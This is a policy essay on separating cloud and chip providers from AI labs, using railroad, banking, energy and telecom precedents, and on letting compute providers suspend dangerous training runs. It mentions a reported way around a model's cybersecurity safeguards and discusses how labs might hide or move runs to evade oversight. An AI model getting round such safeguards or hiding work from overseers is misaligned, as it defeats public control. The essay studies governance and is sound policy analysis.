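Competition authorities have to prove harm case by case, but in several industries lawmakers have gone further and forbidden the owner of a railroad, bank or network from owning the businesses that depend on it. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) collects the reasons American officials gave for such rules, the main one being to remove conflicts of interest. When the Justice Department broke up AT&T, the national telephone company, in the 1980s, it argued that a ban on mistreating competitors would not be enough, because AT&T would still have a reason to mistreat them.

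Officials also wanted to stop companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, to keep essential services stable, to encourage variety in products such as television programmes, and to limit private power. Separation was practical too, because ownership is easier to check than favouritism. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, once called subtle forms of favouritism "numerous and difficult to detect". A cloud provider's failure to question a lab would be even harder to detect.

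### Railroads and coal

By 1900 six American railroads owned 90 per cent of the country's anthracite, a hard coal. They also carried it to market, and independent mines complained that the railroads would not give them enough freight cars. The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore included a "commodities clause". It barred a railroad from carrying across state lines any goods that it had produced, that it owned in whole or in part, or in which it had "any interest, direct or indirect". Congress exempted timber and anything the railroad needed for its own operations.

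The government took these words to cover any shares in a coal company, and sued the Delaware and Hudson and several other railroads. Together the railroads carried about four-fifths of the 61 million tons of anthracite distributed in 1905. They or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75 per cent of that coal, or more than half of all the anthracite sold.

In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's reading and held that "interest" meant a legal interest in the coal itself. A shareholder owns part of a company but not the company's goods, so a railroad could hold shares in a coal company and carry its coal, provided the coal company was a genuine separate corporation. A railroad could even carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal in good faith before transporting it.

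The court noted that the Senate had voted down two amendments that would have covered share ownership. It also wanted to avoid deciding whether the Constitution allowed Congress to pass the broader rule. Finally, it found that a literal reading led to an absurd result, because it would bar a railroad from carrying coal it had mined and then sold but let it carry coal it had bought and then sold.

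The decision did little to reduce the conflict of interest. Suppose a railroad owned every share in a coal company that made $1 of profit per ton. The railroad could no longer earn that dollar by carrying and selling its own coal, but could receive it as a dividend. It therefore had as much reason as before to give the coal company more rail cars than it gave a competing mine.

The same loophole would cover minority stakes in labs. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, but they don't give it ownership of Claude's weights. If a law barred cloud companies from running models in which they had an interest, and a court read "interest" as the judges did in 1909, Amazon could keep its stake and continue running Claude. To prevent this, the law would have to explicitly name shares, convertible notes and rights to a share of revenue.

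Some railroads kept their coal businesses by reorganizing them. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western created a coal company with $6.8 million in capital. The railroad's shareholders owned the new company, which bought the railroad's coal at the mine. The railroad's vice-president was the coal company's president, and the two companies shared directors and an office. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they were not dealing at arm's length. But the Court required them only to change their contract and did not object to their having the same shareholders (LeDuc, 1965, *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause*).

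The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter when a railroad openly ran a coal company. In 1911 it ruled against the Lehigh Valley Railroad, which had used its shares in a coal company to run it like one of the railroad's own departments. In 1920 it ordered the Reading group to separate its railroad and coal businesses, using antitrust law to deal with contracts that the commodities clause did not cover. Khan concludes that by the 1920s the courts treated any unity of control as a violation.

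Later decisions were more lenient. In *United States v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway Co* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed one holding company to own both a railroad and the manufacturer whose goods the railroad carried. The court considered the question again in *United States v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1948). Bethlehem Steel owned nearly all of a small railroad and of the steel company that provided about 70 per cent of the railroad's revenue. The court agreed that Bethlehem could favour either business at the other's expense, but held that this power was lawful if Bethlehem did not use it. The judges admitted that they might have decided differently if the question had been new, but a Senate committee had considered extending the clause to affiliated companies in 1939 and dropped the idea as "far too drastic".

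A rule against the misuse of power worked tolerably for railroads because someone would notice the misuse and could complain, such as a mine owner who got too few rail cars. If a cloud company ignores signs that its partner lab is doing something dangerous, no customer loses anything, so probably nobody will complain until the harm is done.

The clause slowly led to some separations. The Pennsylvania Railroad sold its anthracite interests in 1917, and a court approved the Lehigh Valley's separation plan in 1923. Confusion over who was responsible hampered enforcement. LeDuc cites a court that gave the main duty to the railroad regulator, while the regulator thought it belonged to the Justice Department. Other railroads kept a large interest in coal. Adams, in *Coalminers and Coordination Rights*, describes how the Norfolk and Western came to own 300,000 acres of coal land. More than a third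 of the coal it hauled came from mine operators who paid it royalties, and the courts' narrow reading of the clause let this continue.

### Banks and commerce

Banking is the closest of these precedents to a check on AI labs, because a bank must be able to refuse its customers. American law has long kept banks separate from ordinary commerce, partly to protect their judgement about whom to lend to. A bank that owned a copper company might deny credit to its competitors, or lend to the company when it should not.

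The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required any company that controlled two or more banks to sell its other businesses within two years, except those closely related to banking. Companies that controlled only one bank were exempt. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each placed themselves under a one-bank holding company, which left them free to enter other industries. Congress extended the act to those companies the same year.

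The act sets the threshold for control well below majority ownership. A company controls another if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of the other's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can also decide that an investor controls a company if it has a "controlling influence" over the company's management or policies. The act also generally bars a bank holding company from owning more than 5 per cent of the voting shares of an ordinary commercial business.

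In 2020 the Federal Reserve set out when it would presume a controlling influence. One of its tests combines the investor's votes with the amount of business that the two companies do together:

| Investor's share of the votes | Business with the investor that triggers the presumption, as a share of the other company's annual revenue or expenses |
|---|---|
| 5 to just under 10 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
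| 10 to just under 15 per cent | 5 per cent or more |
| 15 to just under 25 per cent | 2 per cent or more |

The Federal Reserve also presumes control if the investor owns a third or more of the company's total equity, even if most of those shares have no votes. Companies can try to rebut either presumption.

This approach accounts for the fact that a shareholder who is also a major supplier has more influence than either role would give it alone. If Microsoft's stake of about 24 per cent in OpenAI carries votes, Microsoft would be presumed to control OpenAI under a similar test, because payments to Microsoft make up far more than 2 per cent of OpenAI's expenses. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would probably pass, since it carries almost no votes and is well below a third of the equity.

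Congress and regulators later loosened the separation. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let qualifying banking groups own insurers and securities firms and hold temporary investments in non-financial companies. Some of the largest banks then stored aluminium, supplied crude oil and ran power plants. Khan writes that many of them sold much of this business after it attracted public attention in 2013. The Federal Reserve proposed tighter rules in 2016 but had not completed them when she wrote.

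Commercial firms can also enter banking by owning an industrial loan company, a kind of lender. Walmart and several other retailers tried to acquire one in the 2000s. Critics feared that Walmart would press its bank to ignore credit problems, and Walmart withdrew its application in 2007. Regulators approved an application from the payments company Square in 2020.

Some evidence supports the critics' fear that a supplier will favor customers that share its owner. *Related Lending* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2003) examines Mexican banks in the 1990s that lent to companies controlled by the banks' owners. These loans made up about a fifth of commercial lending. The banks charged the related companies about 4 percentage points less interest than other borrowers, even though the related companies were more likely to default and the banks recovered less when they did.

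The finding applies more directly to Google and DeepMind than to a minority shareholder such as Amazon, because the Mexican owners controlled both the banks and the borrowers. Mexico's bank supervision was also weak at the time. But depositors and taxpayers bore much of the loss when a loan failed, just as the public would bear much of the harm from a misused AI system.

Separation also has drawbacks. Khan cites the legal scholar Mehrsa Baradaran's argument that letting commercial firms own banks would make the banking system more diverse and secure. Where a bank and another company do share an owner, US law applies a milder rule, which generally limits the bank's loans to any one affiliate to 10 per cent of the bank's capital and its loans to all affiliates to 20 per cent.

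### Electricity and gas networks in Europe

Many European energy companies used to own both power plants and the high-voltage grid that carried everyone's electricity. Gas companies likewise owned pipelines. In 2003 the European Union required them to put these networks into separate companies with their own management. Four years later, a European Commission inquiry concluded that this had not worked well enough, because network companies still favoured their affiliates and had little reason to build connections that would let in competitors.

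The Commission wanted to make energy groups give up control of their networks. France and Germany led the opposition, and the rules adopted in 2009 offered three models:

| Model | Who owns the network | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership separation | A company independent of energy producers and suppliers | The owner |
| Independent system operator | The energy group | A separate company, which decides on access and plans investment |
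| Independent transmission operator | The energy group, through a subsidiary | The subsidiary, under strict rules on staff, pay and information |

Even under full ownership separation, an energy producer may own a minority of a network company if it has no voting rights and cannot appoint directors. The rule prevents control but allows a financial interest. A similar rule for AI would let Amazon and Google keep their shares in Anthropic, and a cloud company could own even 49 per cent of a lab if it had no voting rights.

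The independent transmission operator model deals with managers' motives more thoroughly. Its managers and staff cannot own shares in the rest of the group, and their pay cannot depend on the group's results. Most of the senior managers must not have worked elsewhere in the group in the three years before their appointment, and after leaving they must wait four years before working there. A compliance officer watches for discrimination, and the regulator can force the company to make investments it planned but did not carry out.

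Rules like these would solve one of the problems with separating Google Cloud from DeepMind inside Alphabet, because Google Cloud's managers could no longer receive Alphabet shares. But the European rules let a parent company keep a say over its subsidiary's yearly budget, debt and dividends. If Alphabet had the same rights, a Google Cloud manager who refused a request from DeepMind would keep her salary, but Alphabet might leave her division short of money the following year.

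Some energy groups sold their grids and others kept them. E.ON, a German group, agreed to sell its high-voltage network to settle an antitrust case in which the European Commission suspected it of favouring its own power plants. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, bought the network. Vattenfall also sold its German network. EDF in France kept its grid company, RTE, under the transmission operator model. The EU retained all three models when it rewrote its electricity rules in 2019.

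Economic studies give little support to the idea that full separation is always best. *Ownership unbundling and investment in electricity markets* (Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, 2013) examined 16 European countries from 1998 to 2008 and found that separating ownership increased competition but reduced total investment. *Ownership unbundling of natural gas transmission networks* (Growitsch and Stronzik, 2014) examined gas prices in 18 EU countries and found that ownership separation had no effect on customers' prices, while the milder requirement of a separate legal company lowered them.

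The electricity study covers the years before the 2009 rules took effect, and countries that separated early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected investment. There is less direct evidence on discrimination, and it comes mainly from the Commission's inquiry and antitrust cases, which showed problems at integrated companies but did not measure how much each model reduced them. For AI, the investment result suggests that separation could reduce investment, because a cloud company that cannot share in a lab's profits may build fewer data centres for it.

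### BT and Openreach

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, owned most of the lines into homes and also sold phone and broadband services over them. Competitors such as TalkTalk had to use BT's lines to reach their customers. In 2005 BT promised Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, that it would run the lines through a separate division called Openreach. In return, Ofcom did not refer BT to the competition authorities, which could have broken it up.

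In January 2006 BT opened Openreach, a functionally separate division with its own managers, staff and brand. Openreach had to offer competitors the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems, and a board within BT checked that it did. The arrangement did much to open up access, and competitors soon connected millions of homes using Openreach's lines.

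Separate management did less to make Openreach independent of BT. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still influence Openreach's big decisions, especially on investment, to favour its own retail business. BT controlled Openreach's budget, and Openreach's chief executive reported to the head of BT. Ofcom also found that Openreach did not consult competitors enough about its plans. The following year Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused the contract terms on late installations to cut the compensation it owed to other telecoms companies.

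Ofcom was preparing to impose legal separation when BT agreed to it in March 2017. Openreach became a company with a board whose members are mostly independent of BT, and about 30,000 employees later moved to it. BT kept the shares, ownership of the physical network and the power to set Openreach's overall budget. Ofcom preferred this to a forced sale, which it expected to be slower and more expensive, partly because of BT's large pension scheme.

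Ofcom set up a unit to monitor the new arrangement, and its reports have been broadly favourable, finding that Openreach makes more of its own decisions and consults competitors about them in confidence. BT's control of funding remains the main limit on Openreach's independence. For instance, Openreach's plan to bring fibre to 25 million homes and businesses depended on BT agreeing to pay for it.

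Functional separation of Openreach from the rest of BT lasted more than a decade before Ofcom decided that it was too weak. It worked best for routine orders, where Ofcom could compare how quickly Openreach served BT and other companies, and worst for large, infrequent decisions, which were hard to compare. Starting a frontier training run is a large, infrequent decision, so a separate Google Cloud might treat ordinary customers fairly long before it could refuse DeepMind's largest request.

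### How the rules would apply to labs

Each precedent draws the line in a different place. This table treats the compute provider as the railroad, bank or network, and assumes that Microsoft's shares in OpenAI carry votes:

| Rule | Google and DeepMind | Microsoft, 24 per cent of OpenAI | Amazon, 14.7 per cent of Anthropic without votes | A long supply contract alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities clause, as read in 1909 | Barred, unless DeepMind became a genuine separate company | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
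| US banking rules | Barred | Barred | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| EU full ownership separation | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Legal separation, as at Openreach | Allowed, with a separate company and board | No change | No change | No change |

None of the rules in the table would clearly stop Amazon from holding shares in Anthropic, although those shares give it a strong reason not to refuse Anthropic compute. The lawmakers were mostly concerned with control, and a non-voting shareholder has little. A rule as strict as the one for auditors, who may not own any shares in a client, would prohibit Amazon's stake. No rule in the table would prevent Oracle from depending on OpenAI's payments.

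### Why the rules fell out of favour

Separation rules were common in American regulation until about the 1970s. Khan traces their decline to two changes that reinforced each other. Lawmakers began to replace detailed regulation with competition, expecting antitrust law to restrain dominant companies, but antitrust law then became more lenient.

The second change owed much to economists and lawyers of the Chicago School, who argued that common ownership of successive stages of production was nearly always harmless. They said a company with a monopoly at one stage could not gain a second monopoly profit by expanding into the next, and would take business from competitors there only if it was more efficient. They also expected integration to lower prices, because a combined company would add one profit margin instead of two. US antitrust officials challenged no mergers between suppliers and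 customers for a decade after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

These arguments are about prices and output, and may be correct about both, but they don't settle whether a supplier would stop a customer from doing something dangerous.

By 1986 the FCC had decided that its rules separating telephone and computing services were reducing efficiency and innovation. The same objection applies to AI, where chip and model designers gain from working closely together. Khan accepts that structural bans will forbid some harmless arrangements, but she thinks their clarity can justify this, particularly when a regulator knows much less than the companies it oversees.

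In other cases, officials dropped a rule because the market had changed. In 1970 the FCC barred the three national television networks from owning a financial interest in the independent programmes they broadcast. It ended the rule in 1995, after cable, satellite and video recorders had given producers other ways to reach viewers. The number of independent stations had grown from 65 to 340 by 1990. Khan counts this as a success for the rule, though the new technologies may also have contributed.

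Fair access to the television networks mattered less once producers could reach viewers without them. Ending a rule for the same reason would be a mistake in AI, because a check on a lab weakens as the number of compute providers grows, even though the market begins to look healthy.

### Fair access and the power to refuse

Most of these rules were meant to guarantee service. Congress required railroads to carry everyone's goods on equal terms, and barred them from owning the goods they carried so that they would have less reason to break this rule. After the break-up of AT&T, the local telephone companies had to give every long-distance company equal access. Openreach has a similar duty to BT's competitors. But an infrastructure owner can act as a check on an AI lab only if it is sometimes willing to refuse the lab service.

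A ban on shared ownership can serve both aims, because it removes a reason to refuse competitors unfairly and a reason to keep supplying a partner. A duty to serve everyone equally is harder to reconcile with both. If a cloud company under such a duty suspended a suspicious training run, the lab could complain that other customers had run jobs of the same size without interruption. The company would then have to prove that the run was dangerous, with only partial information about it.

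Electricity grids show that a duty to serve can include a right to refuse. A European grid operator can deny access for lack of capacity, but must give reasons, and it can disconnect a power plant to keep the system stable. This works because engineers can measure capacity, voltage and frequency, so a regulator can check afterwards whether the operator was right. A cloud provider could likewise measure the size of a job or ask for proof that the lab had a required licence, but it could not measure the job's purpose or danger.

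A network operator can also refuse service more easily than a specialist cloud company such as CoreWeave. A power plant usually has only one high-voltage grid to connect to, so it cannot take its business elsewhere. Regulators generally let the grid operator recover its approved costs from customers as a whole, so disconnecting one customer does not threaten its survival. CoreWeave's customers can go elsewhere, and it has no regulated way to recover its costs from the rest if it drops one.

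## Proposals to separate cloud and chips from AI labs

Several recent proposals would bring rules like these to cloud computing and AI chips. They are mainly meant to make computing cheaper and ensure fair treatment for start-ups, so they treat a cloud company's freedom to turn customers away as a problem. Even so, some would end ties that now make compute providers reluctant to refuse a lab.

### What each proposal would forbid

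In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman propose barring companies that rent out computing power from also making models or applications. Computing capacity would become a utility like electricity, which people can buy for all kinds of uses. Narechania and Sitaraman do not specify how large a shareholding in a lab would break the rule.

Members of Congress have proposed similar rules for digital platforms in general. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a 2021 bill that did not pass, would have stopped large platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 would have created an agency to regulate such conflicts. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, thinks both bills would probably have covered the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but only after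 officials had examined each platform.

Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, has drafted a full model bill for Congress. Starting one year after enactment, no company that rents out computing infrastructure could "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that develops, sells or uses AI models. The ban would also cover AI applications and software sold over the internet. It would apply to parent companies, so Amazon could not avoid it by putting its cloud in a subsidiary. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

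The reach of the ban depends on how the draft defines control and "beneficial interest". One company controls another if it holds at least 25 per cent of the stock, has a right to 25 per cent of the profits or can appoint 25 per cent of the directors. Other kinds of power over major decisions can also count. The draft defines a "beneficial interest" as access to another company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions, whereas the term normally means a financial stake.

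*AI Neutrality*, by Ramzanali and Rajan, would require model developers such as Anthropic to treat similar customers alike, including customers they own or have invested in. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf to avoid helping a competitor. The proposal does not bind cloud companies or limit who can own a lab. It is relevant to compute mainly because it lists permitted reasons for a supplier to refuse service.

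AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* contains the broadest ideas, in a short list of options without draft legislation. One option would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, and another would make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses. Others would stop model developers from entering other AI markets, chip designers from investing in AI developers, and large technology companies from owning data centres or energy companies.

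### Which ties they would cut

| Tie | General separation of cloud and models | Ramzanali's draft bill | Neutrality rule for model developers | All the AI Now options together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind | Cut | Cut, unless Alphabet stops renting out compute | Kept | Cut |
| Microsoft's 24 per cent of OpenAI | Unclear | Probably cut | Kept | Cut |
| Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic | Unclear | Depends on what Amazon learns about Anthropic | Kept | Cut |
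| SpaceX's lease to Anthropic | Kept | Probably kept | Kept | Kept |
| A lab's own data centre | Probably kept | Kept | Kept | Possibly cut |

Alphabet could comply with the draft bill and still own all the compute DeepMind uses. Ramzanali exempts private clouds, computers a company runs for itself, because businesses of all sizes have them. He accepts that Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. Alphabet could sell the part of Google Cloud that serves outside customers and keep the data centres where it trains Gemini. The sale would help Anthropic, whose supplier would no longer own a competing lab, but DeepMind would still have no outside supplier that could refuse it compute.

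If the law closed this gap and DeepMind had to rent from an independent Google Cloud, some of the benefits of designing chips and models together could disappear, even if the two companies shared plans under contract. Ramzanali's bill would also forbid a cloud company from favouring a partner when supply is short, so the new company could not reward DeepMind for helping with a chip by supplying it first. This neutrality rule would cause part of the loss, which lawmakers could reduce by allowing design partners limited early access.

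Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows a weakness of percentage thresholds. When Ramzanali published his draft in September 2025, Microsoft had a claim to 49 per cent of OpenAI's future profits up to a limit, well above the draft's 25 per cent threshold for control. The stake of about 27 per cent that it held after the October restructuring would also have counted as control. By September 2026 the stake had fallen to 24 per cent, just below the threshold, even though it had become more valuable.

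The draft's profit test may also miss Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, because the test refers to a right to profits and a court might not count a share of revenue. If OpenAI made $30 of profit on $100 of revenue, a 20 per cent revenue share would give Microsoft $20, equal to two-thirds of the profit. Microsoft would probably fall under the ban anyway, because its partnership with OpenAI gives it access to sensitive information.

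Amazon owns less than 25 per cent of Anthropic and has no board seat, so whether it has a "beneficial interest" could depend on the information it can see. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might be enough. Amazon could respond by cutting off its own access to that information and keeping its shares. That would make it a worse check on Anthropic than it is now, because it would know less about Anthropic's work but would still lose just as much on its shares by refusing Anthropic compute.

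Read literally, this definition also covers suppliers that own no shares. Any large cloud provider learns how much compute a lab expects to need, which is sensitive information, so merely serving a lab could become illegal. A court would probably avoid that result, much as the Supreme Court did with the railroads in 1909, but it might narrow the definition so much that it no longer covered Amazon's stake. A law meant to keep compute providers independent should instead limit all financial interests and let providers receive information for safety purposes.

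Banning chip designers from investing in AI labs would do this more directly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips, so the ban would cover their stakes in labs as well as Nvidia's and AMD's, including non-voting shares.

### Paying for labs without cloud investors

Banning these investments would remove a major source of money for labs. Amazon promised up to $50 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Ramzanali cites research finding that the three largest cloud companies invest in start-ups at rates comparable to those of the biggest venture capital firms.

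The leading labs could probably find other investors, as Anthropic did in its public offering. New labs would find it harder, because they have little revenue and need expensive compute from the start. A law that bans cloud and chip companies from owning shares in labs could reduce this problem by covering only labs that train models above a certain size. A start-up could then take Amazon's money at first, and Amazon would have to sell its shares as the lab approached the frontier. Amazon might invest less if it expected to have to sell, but the chance to sell at a high price would still attract it.

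Ramzanali argues that a forced sale need not hurt shareholders, since they exchange one asset for another. He cites business experts who think the large cloud businesses might be worth more as separate companies, partly because some customers do not want to buy from a competitor. His argument is about selling whole cloud businesses, but it also applies to selling a stake in a lab. Amazon could also distribute its Anthropic shares to its own shareholders and avoid having to find buyers for such a large holding.

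### Leases and labs' own data centres

None of the proposals would end SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, because they restrict ownership and SpaceX has no disclosed shares in Anthropic. The draft bill might, however, force SpaceX to choose between renting out compute and owning xAI. If SpaceX sold xAI, it would lose its main commercial reason to cut Anthropic off. If it stopped renting out compute, Anthropic would lose the supplier with the clearest right to withdraw. The bill may not apply to SpaceX, because its definition of cloud computing refers to a shared pool of resources available on demand, and SpaceX leases whole data centres to Anthropic. In any case, SpaceX would still depend on Anthropic's rent for as long as the lease lasted.

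Separation could also encourage labs to build more of their own compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. Ramzanali's draft would let a lab own a data centre that served only itself, though not a cloud company that served other customers. A lab that disliked an outside provider's questions could therefore legally avoid them by using its own data centre. This is a more serious objection than the loss of investment, because a law meant to divide authority could leave more labs, like DeepMind, without an outside compute provider.

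The AI Now Institute lists two options that might prevent vertical integration. Barring model developers from other AI markets could stop OpenAI from designing chips or running data centres, depending on which markets the law named. Barring large technology companies from owning data centres would apply to Meta and Google, but it would also affect the servers that run their email and search engines. A ban covering only sites large enough for frontier training would be more practical.

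Such a limit would have to cover control as well as ownership. Otherwise a lab could lease the chips, rent the building and hire an operator who followed its orders. The law could require that whoever can switch off the machines own no shares in the lab and not rely on it for most of their income. That would be hard to arrange at a site built for a single customer. Alternatively, lawmakers could let labs own data centres but require outside consent for the largest runs, wherever they take place.

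### Neutrality and the power to refuse

Narechania and Sitaraman pair separation with a duty to serve customers equally, because a cloud company that owns no lab can still choose its customers or charge some of them prices they can't afford. They want clouds "open to all comers", with uniform published prices, and would consider similar duties for chip designers and manufacturers while chips are scarce. Such a duty would protect a small lab from a cloud company that wanted to favour a larger customer. Ramzanali cites an FTC finding that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a big lab it partnered with.

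But the same duty might take away a cloud company's right to refuse a dangerous run, even after separation had removed its financial reason to tolerate one.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest two ways to keep AI from bad actors. The first is to make cloud companies liable for what their customers do, so that the companies have to screen them. Combined with open access, this would mean that a cloud company might have to pay damages whether it served a suspicious customer or refused. The second, a licence for every user of cloud computing or models, fits open access much better. The cloud company would serve all licence holders on equal terms and refuse everyone else, and the licensing body would judge who was safe.

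Ramzanali's draft has no such licence. It forbids cloud companies from discriminating among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. His explanation limits this protection to customers "seeking lawful and reasonable use", but the draft omits those words. The draft requires companies to publish their policies on denying service, which implies that they may sometimes deny it, but does not list acceptable reasons.

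Under the draft, a lab whose run was suspended could sue for three times its loss, arguing that a similarly situated customer's run had continued. Current US antitrust law creates this risk mainly for companies that jointly refuse to serve a customer. The draft would extend it to a company acting alone.

Other parts of the bill would further weaken a cloud company's refusal to serve a lab. The company would have to transfer a customer's data to another provider on request, at no charge and without undue delay. The data include anything the customer generated, which would probably cover the weights of a half-trained model. The draft makes no exception for a suspended job, so a lab could move its work to a more willing provider.

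The bill would also leave providers and regulators with less information. It would finalize a rule proposed in 2024 that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of certain foreign customers, but drop its requirement to report large AI training runs. Some civil society groups had objected that this requirement did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Those may be good reasons to rewrite it, but dropping it would remove a way for the government to learn about the runs that most need a check.

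### Working through one list of exceptions

Ramzanali and Rajan include reasons for refusal in their neutrality rule for model developers. If the same list were applied to compute, much would depend on how those reasons are worded.

| Exception in the draft | Would it let a cloud company stop a dangerous run by a US lab? |
|---|---|
| The customer is controlled by a foreign adversary | No |
| The customer is on a government list, such as one of national security risks | Only if the government has listed the lab |
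| The supplier is complying with a law or court order | Only if such a law or order exists |
| Malicious or illegal activity, or a security incident | Perhaps, but the wording may defeat the purpose |

The last exception has a drafting problem. As worded, nothing in the section requires a supplier to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses the supplier from protecting anyone. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly meant to permit such protection, since they write that the rule should account for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Congress could fix this by writing that nothing in the section prevents a supplier from taking these steps.

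Even the corrected exception would work poorly for compute. It would let a cloud company cut off a lab's AI agents if they were attacking another company's network. But a training run that may produce a dangerous model is probably legal, its developers may mean no harm, and no security incident has happened yet. The cloud company would have to guess how a court would later classify the run.

A rule for compute would work better if it used facts that a provider can measure and left the judgement of danger to a public body. It might look like this:

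| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| When must a provider suspend a job? | When a run exceeds a set size without approval, or uses far more compute than the lab declared |
| For how long? | Up to 14 days, unless a public agency extends the suspension |
| Can the lab move the job? | Not to any other provider or to its own machines until the agency decides |
| Who pays for a mistake? | The provider owes no damages if it acted in good faith on a listed ground |
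| How can the lab object? | It receives written reasons and can appeal quickly to a court |

Suppose a lab gets approval to use 50,000 chips for 60 days, and the provider's records show it using 100,000. The provider suspends the run and informs the agency. If the lab has an innocent explanation, such as restarting work lost in a fault, the agency can let the run resume within the 14 days. The provider does not have to read the lab's code or prove that the model is dangerous.

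Written this way, an equal-treatment rule would strengthen the check. Microsoft would be legally required to suspend OpenAI's run on the same facts that would lead it to suspend an unaffiliated customer's. The rule would still miss a dangerous run that stayed within its approved size, and a provider with a large stake in a lab might try to overlook the lab's use of extra chips, so the agency would need to audit the provider's records. Limits on moving a run to another provider would require legislation, as would protection from damages, because private contracts cannot bind other providers or prevent outsiders from suing.

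### The case that the market is already competitive

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) give reasons to be cautious about structural rules. They wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, though the authors take sole responsibility for their views.

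They argue that market shares and profit margins give a static picture of a fast-changing industry. Large and small AI companies have attracted heavy investment, and many developers can start from an open model instead of paying to train a new one. Demand is also moving from very large training runs to adapting and running models, work that smaller cloud companies can host. They find limited evidence that the large cloud companies have unduly restricted the choices of the labs they support. They therefore prefer targeted action on proven problems to a general presumption against integration.

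However, Meyers and Bourreau also report that the largest cloud companies appear to be winning an even higher share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers, which they call a potential concern. Many of the largest compute contracts came after their June 2025 paper, including OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. SpaceX became one of Anthropic's main suppliers within months, which supports their view that smaller suppliers can grow.

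If they are right, the competition argument for separation weakens, but the case for a check on labs does not. A lab with many eager suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses. Stronger competition would therefore make a rule on joint consent or suspended jobs more useful, even if it removed the price argument for breaking up Google Cloud.

A US law could break up American companies while leaving intact Chinese competitors such as Alibaba, which runs a large cloud and develops the Qwen models. If separation slowed American labs, the lead in AI might shift to developers that no American check could reach. Ramzanali argues that separation would help US leadership in AI because an inefficient cloud market already harms it.

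He gives no estimate of the effect. Anthropic's recent record suggests that a lab can lead without owning its compute. The company rents most of what it uses and sells more model access to businesses than Google does. But separating existing companies could delay new data centres while managers divided staff, contracts and chips, and his one-year deadline seems short for a business the size of Google Cloud. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would carry much less risk.

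### Ordering a lab to stop

A government could also leave ownership alone and order the lab itself to stop. The United States did something close to this on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier, according to Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

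Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying system, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group of users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the case the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

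Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

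The episode is good evidence that a government can stop the sale of a model without going through a compute provider. Anthropic rented its computing power but turned the models off itself. An integrated company such as Google could have complied with the same order in the same way. A separate owner of compute is therefore unnecessary when officials know about a model and its developer obeys.

The order dealt with access by foreign nationals, so it did not test the harder cases. Under its terms, American employees could have continued to use the models inside Anthropic, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop training. A secret project run entirely by Americans in an American data centre would probably fall outside export controls, and officials might not know it existed.

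| Situation | Order to a company that owns its compute | Order to a lab that rents its compute |
|---|---|---|
| The lab obeys | The work stops | The work stops |
| The lab hides the work | Officials must rely on the company's own records | The provider's records may reveal it |
| The lab disobeys | Officials must take over the site or cut its power | Officials can order the provider to switch off the machines |
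| The order is wrong | The company can go to court | The lab can go to court, and the provider may object too |

Separating compute from labs helps when a lab hides work or disobeys, but only if the compute provider is honest. A provider with billions of dollars invested in the lab might help conceal the work. The provider's independence would therefore still matter even if a government made every decision to stop the work.

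### Giving more power to the state

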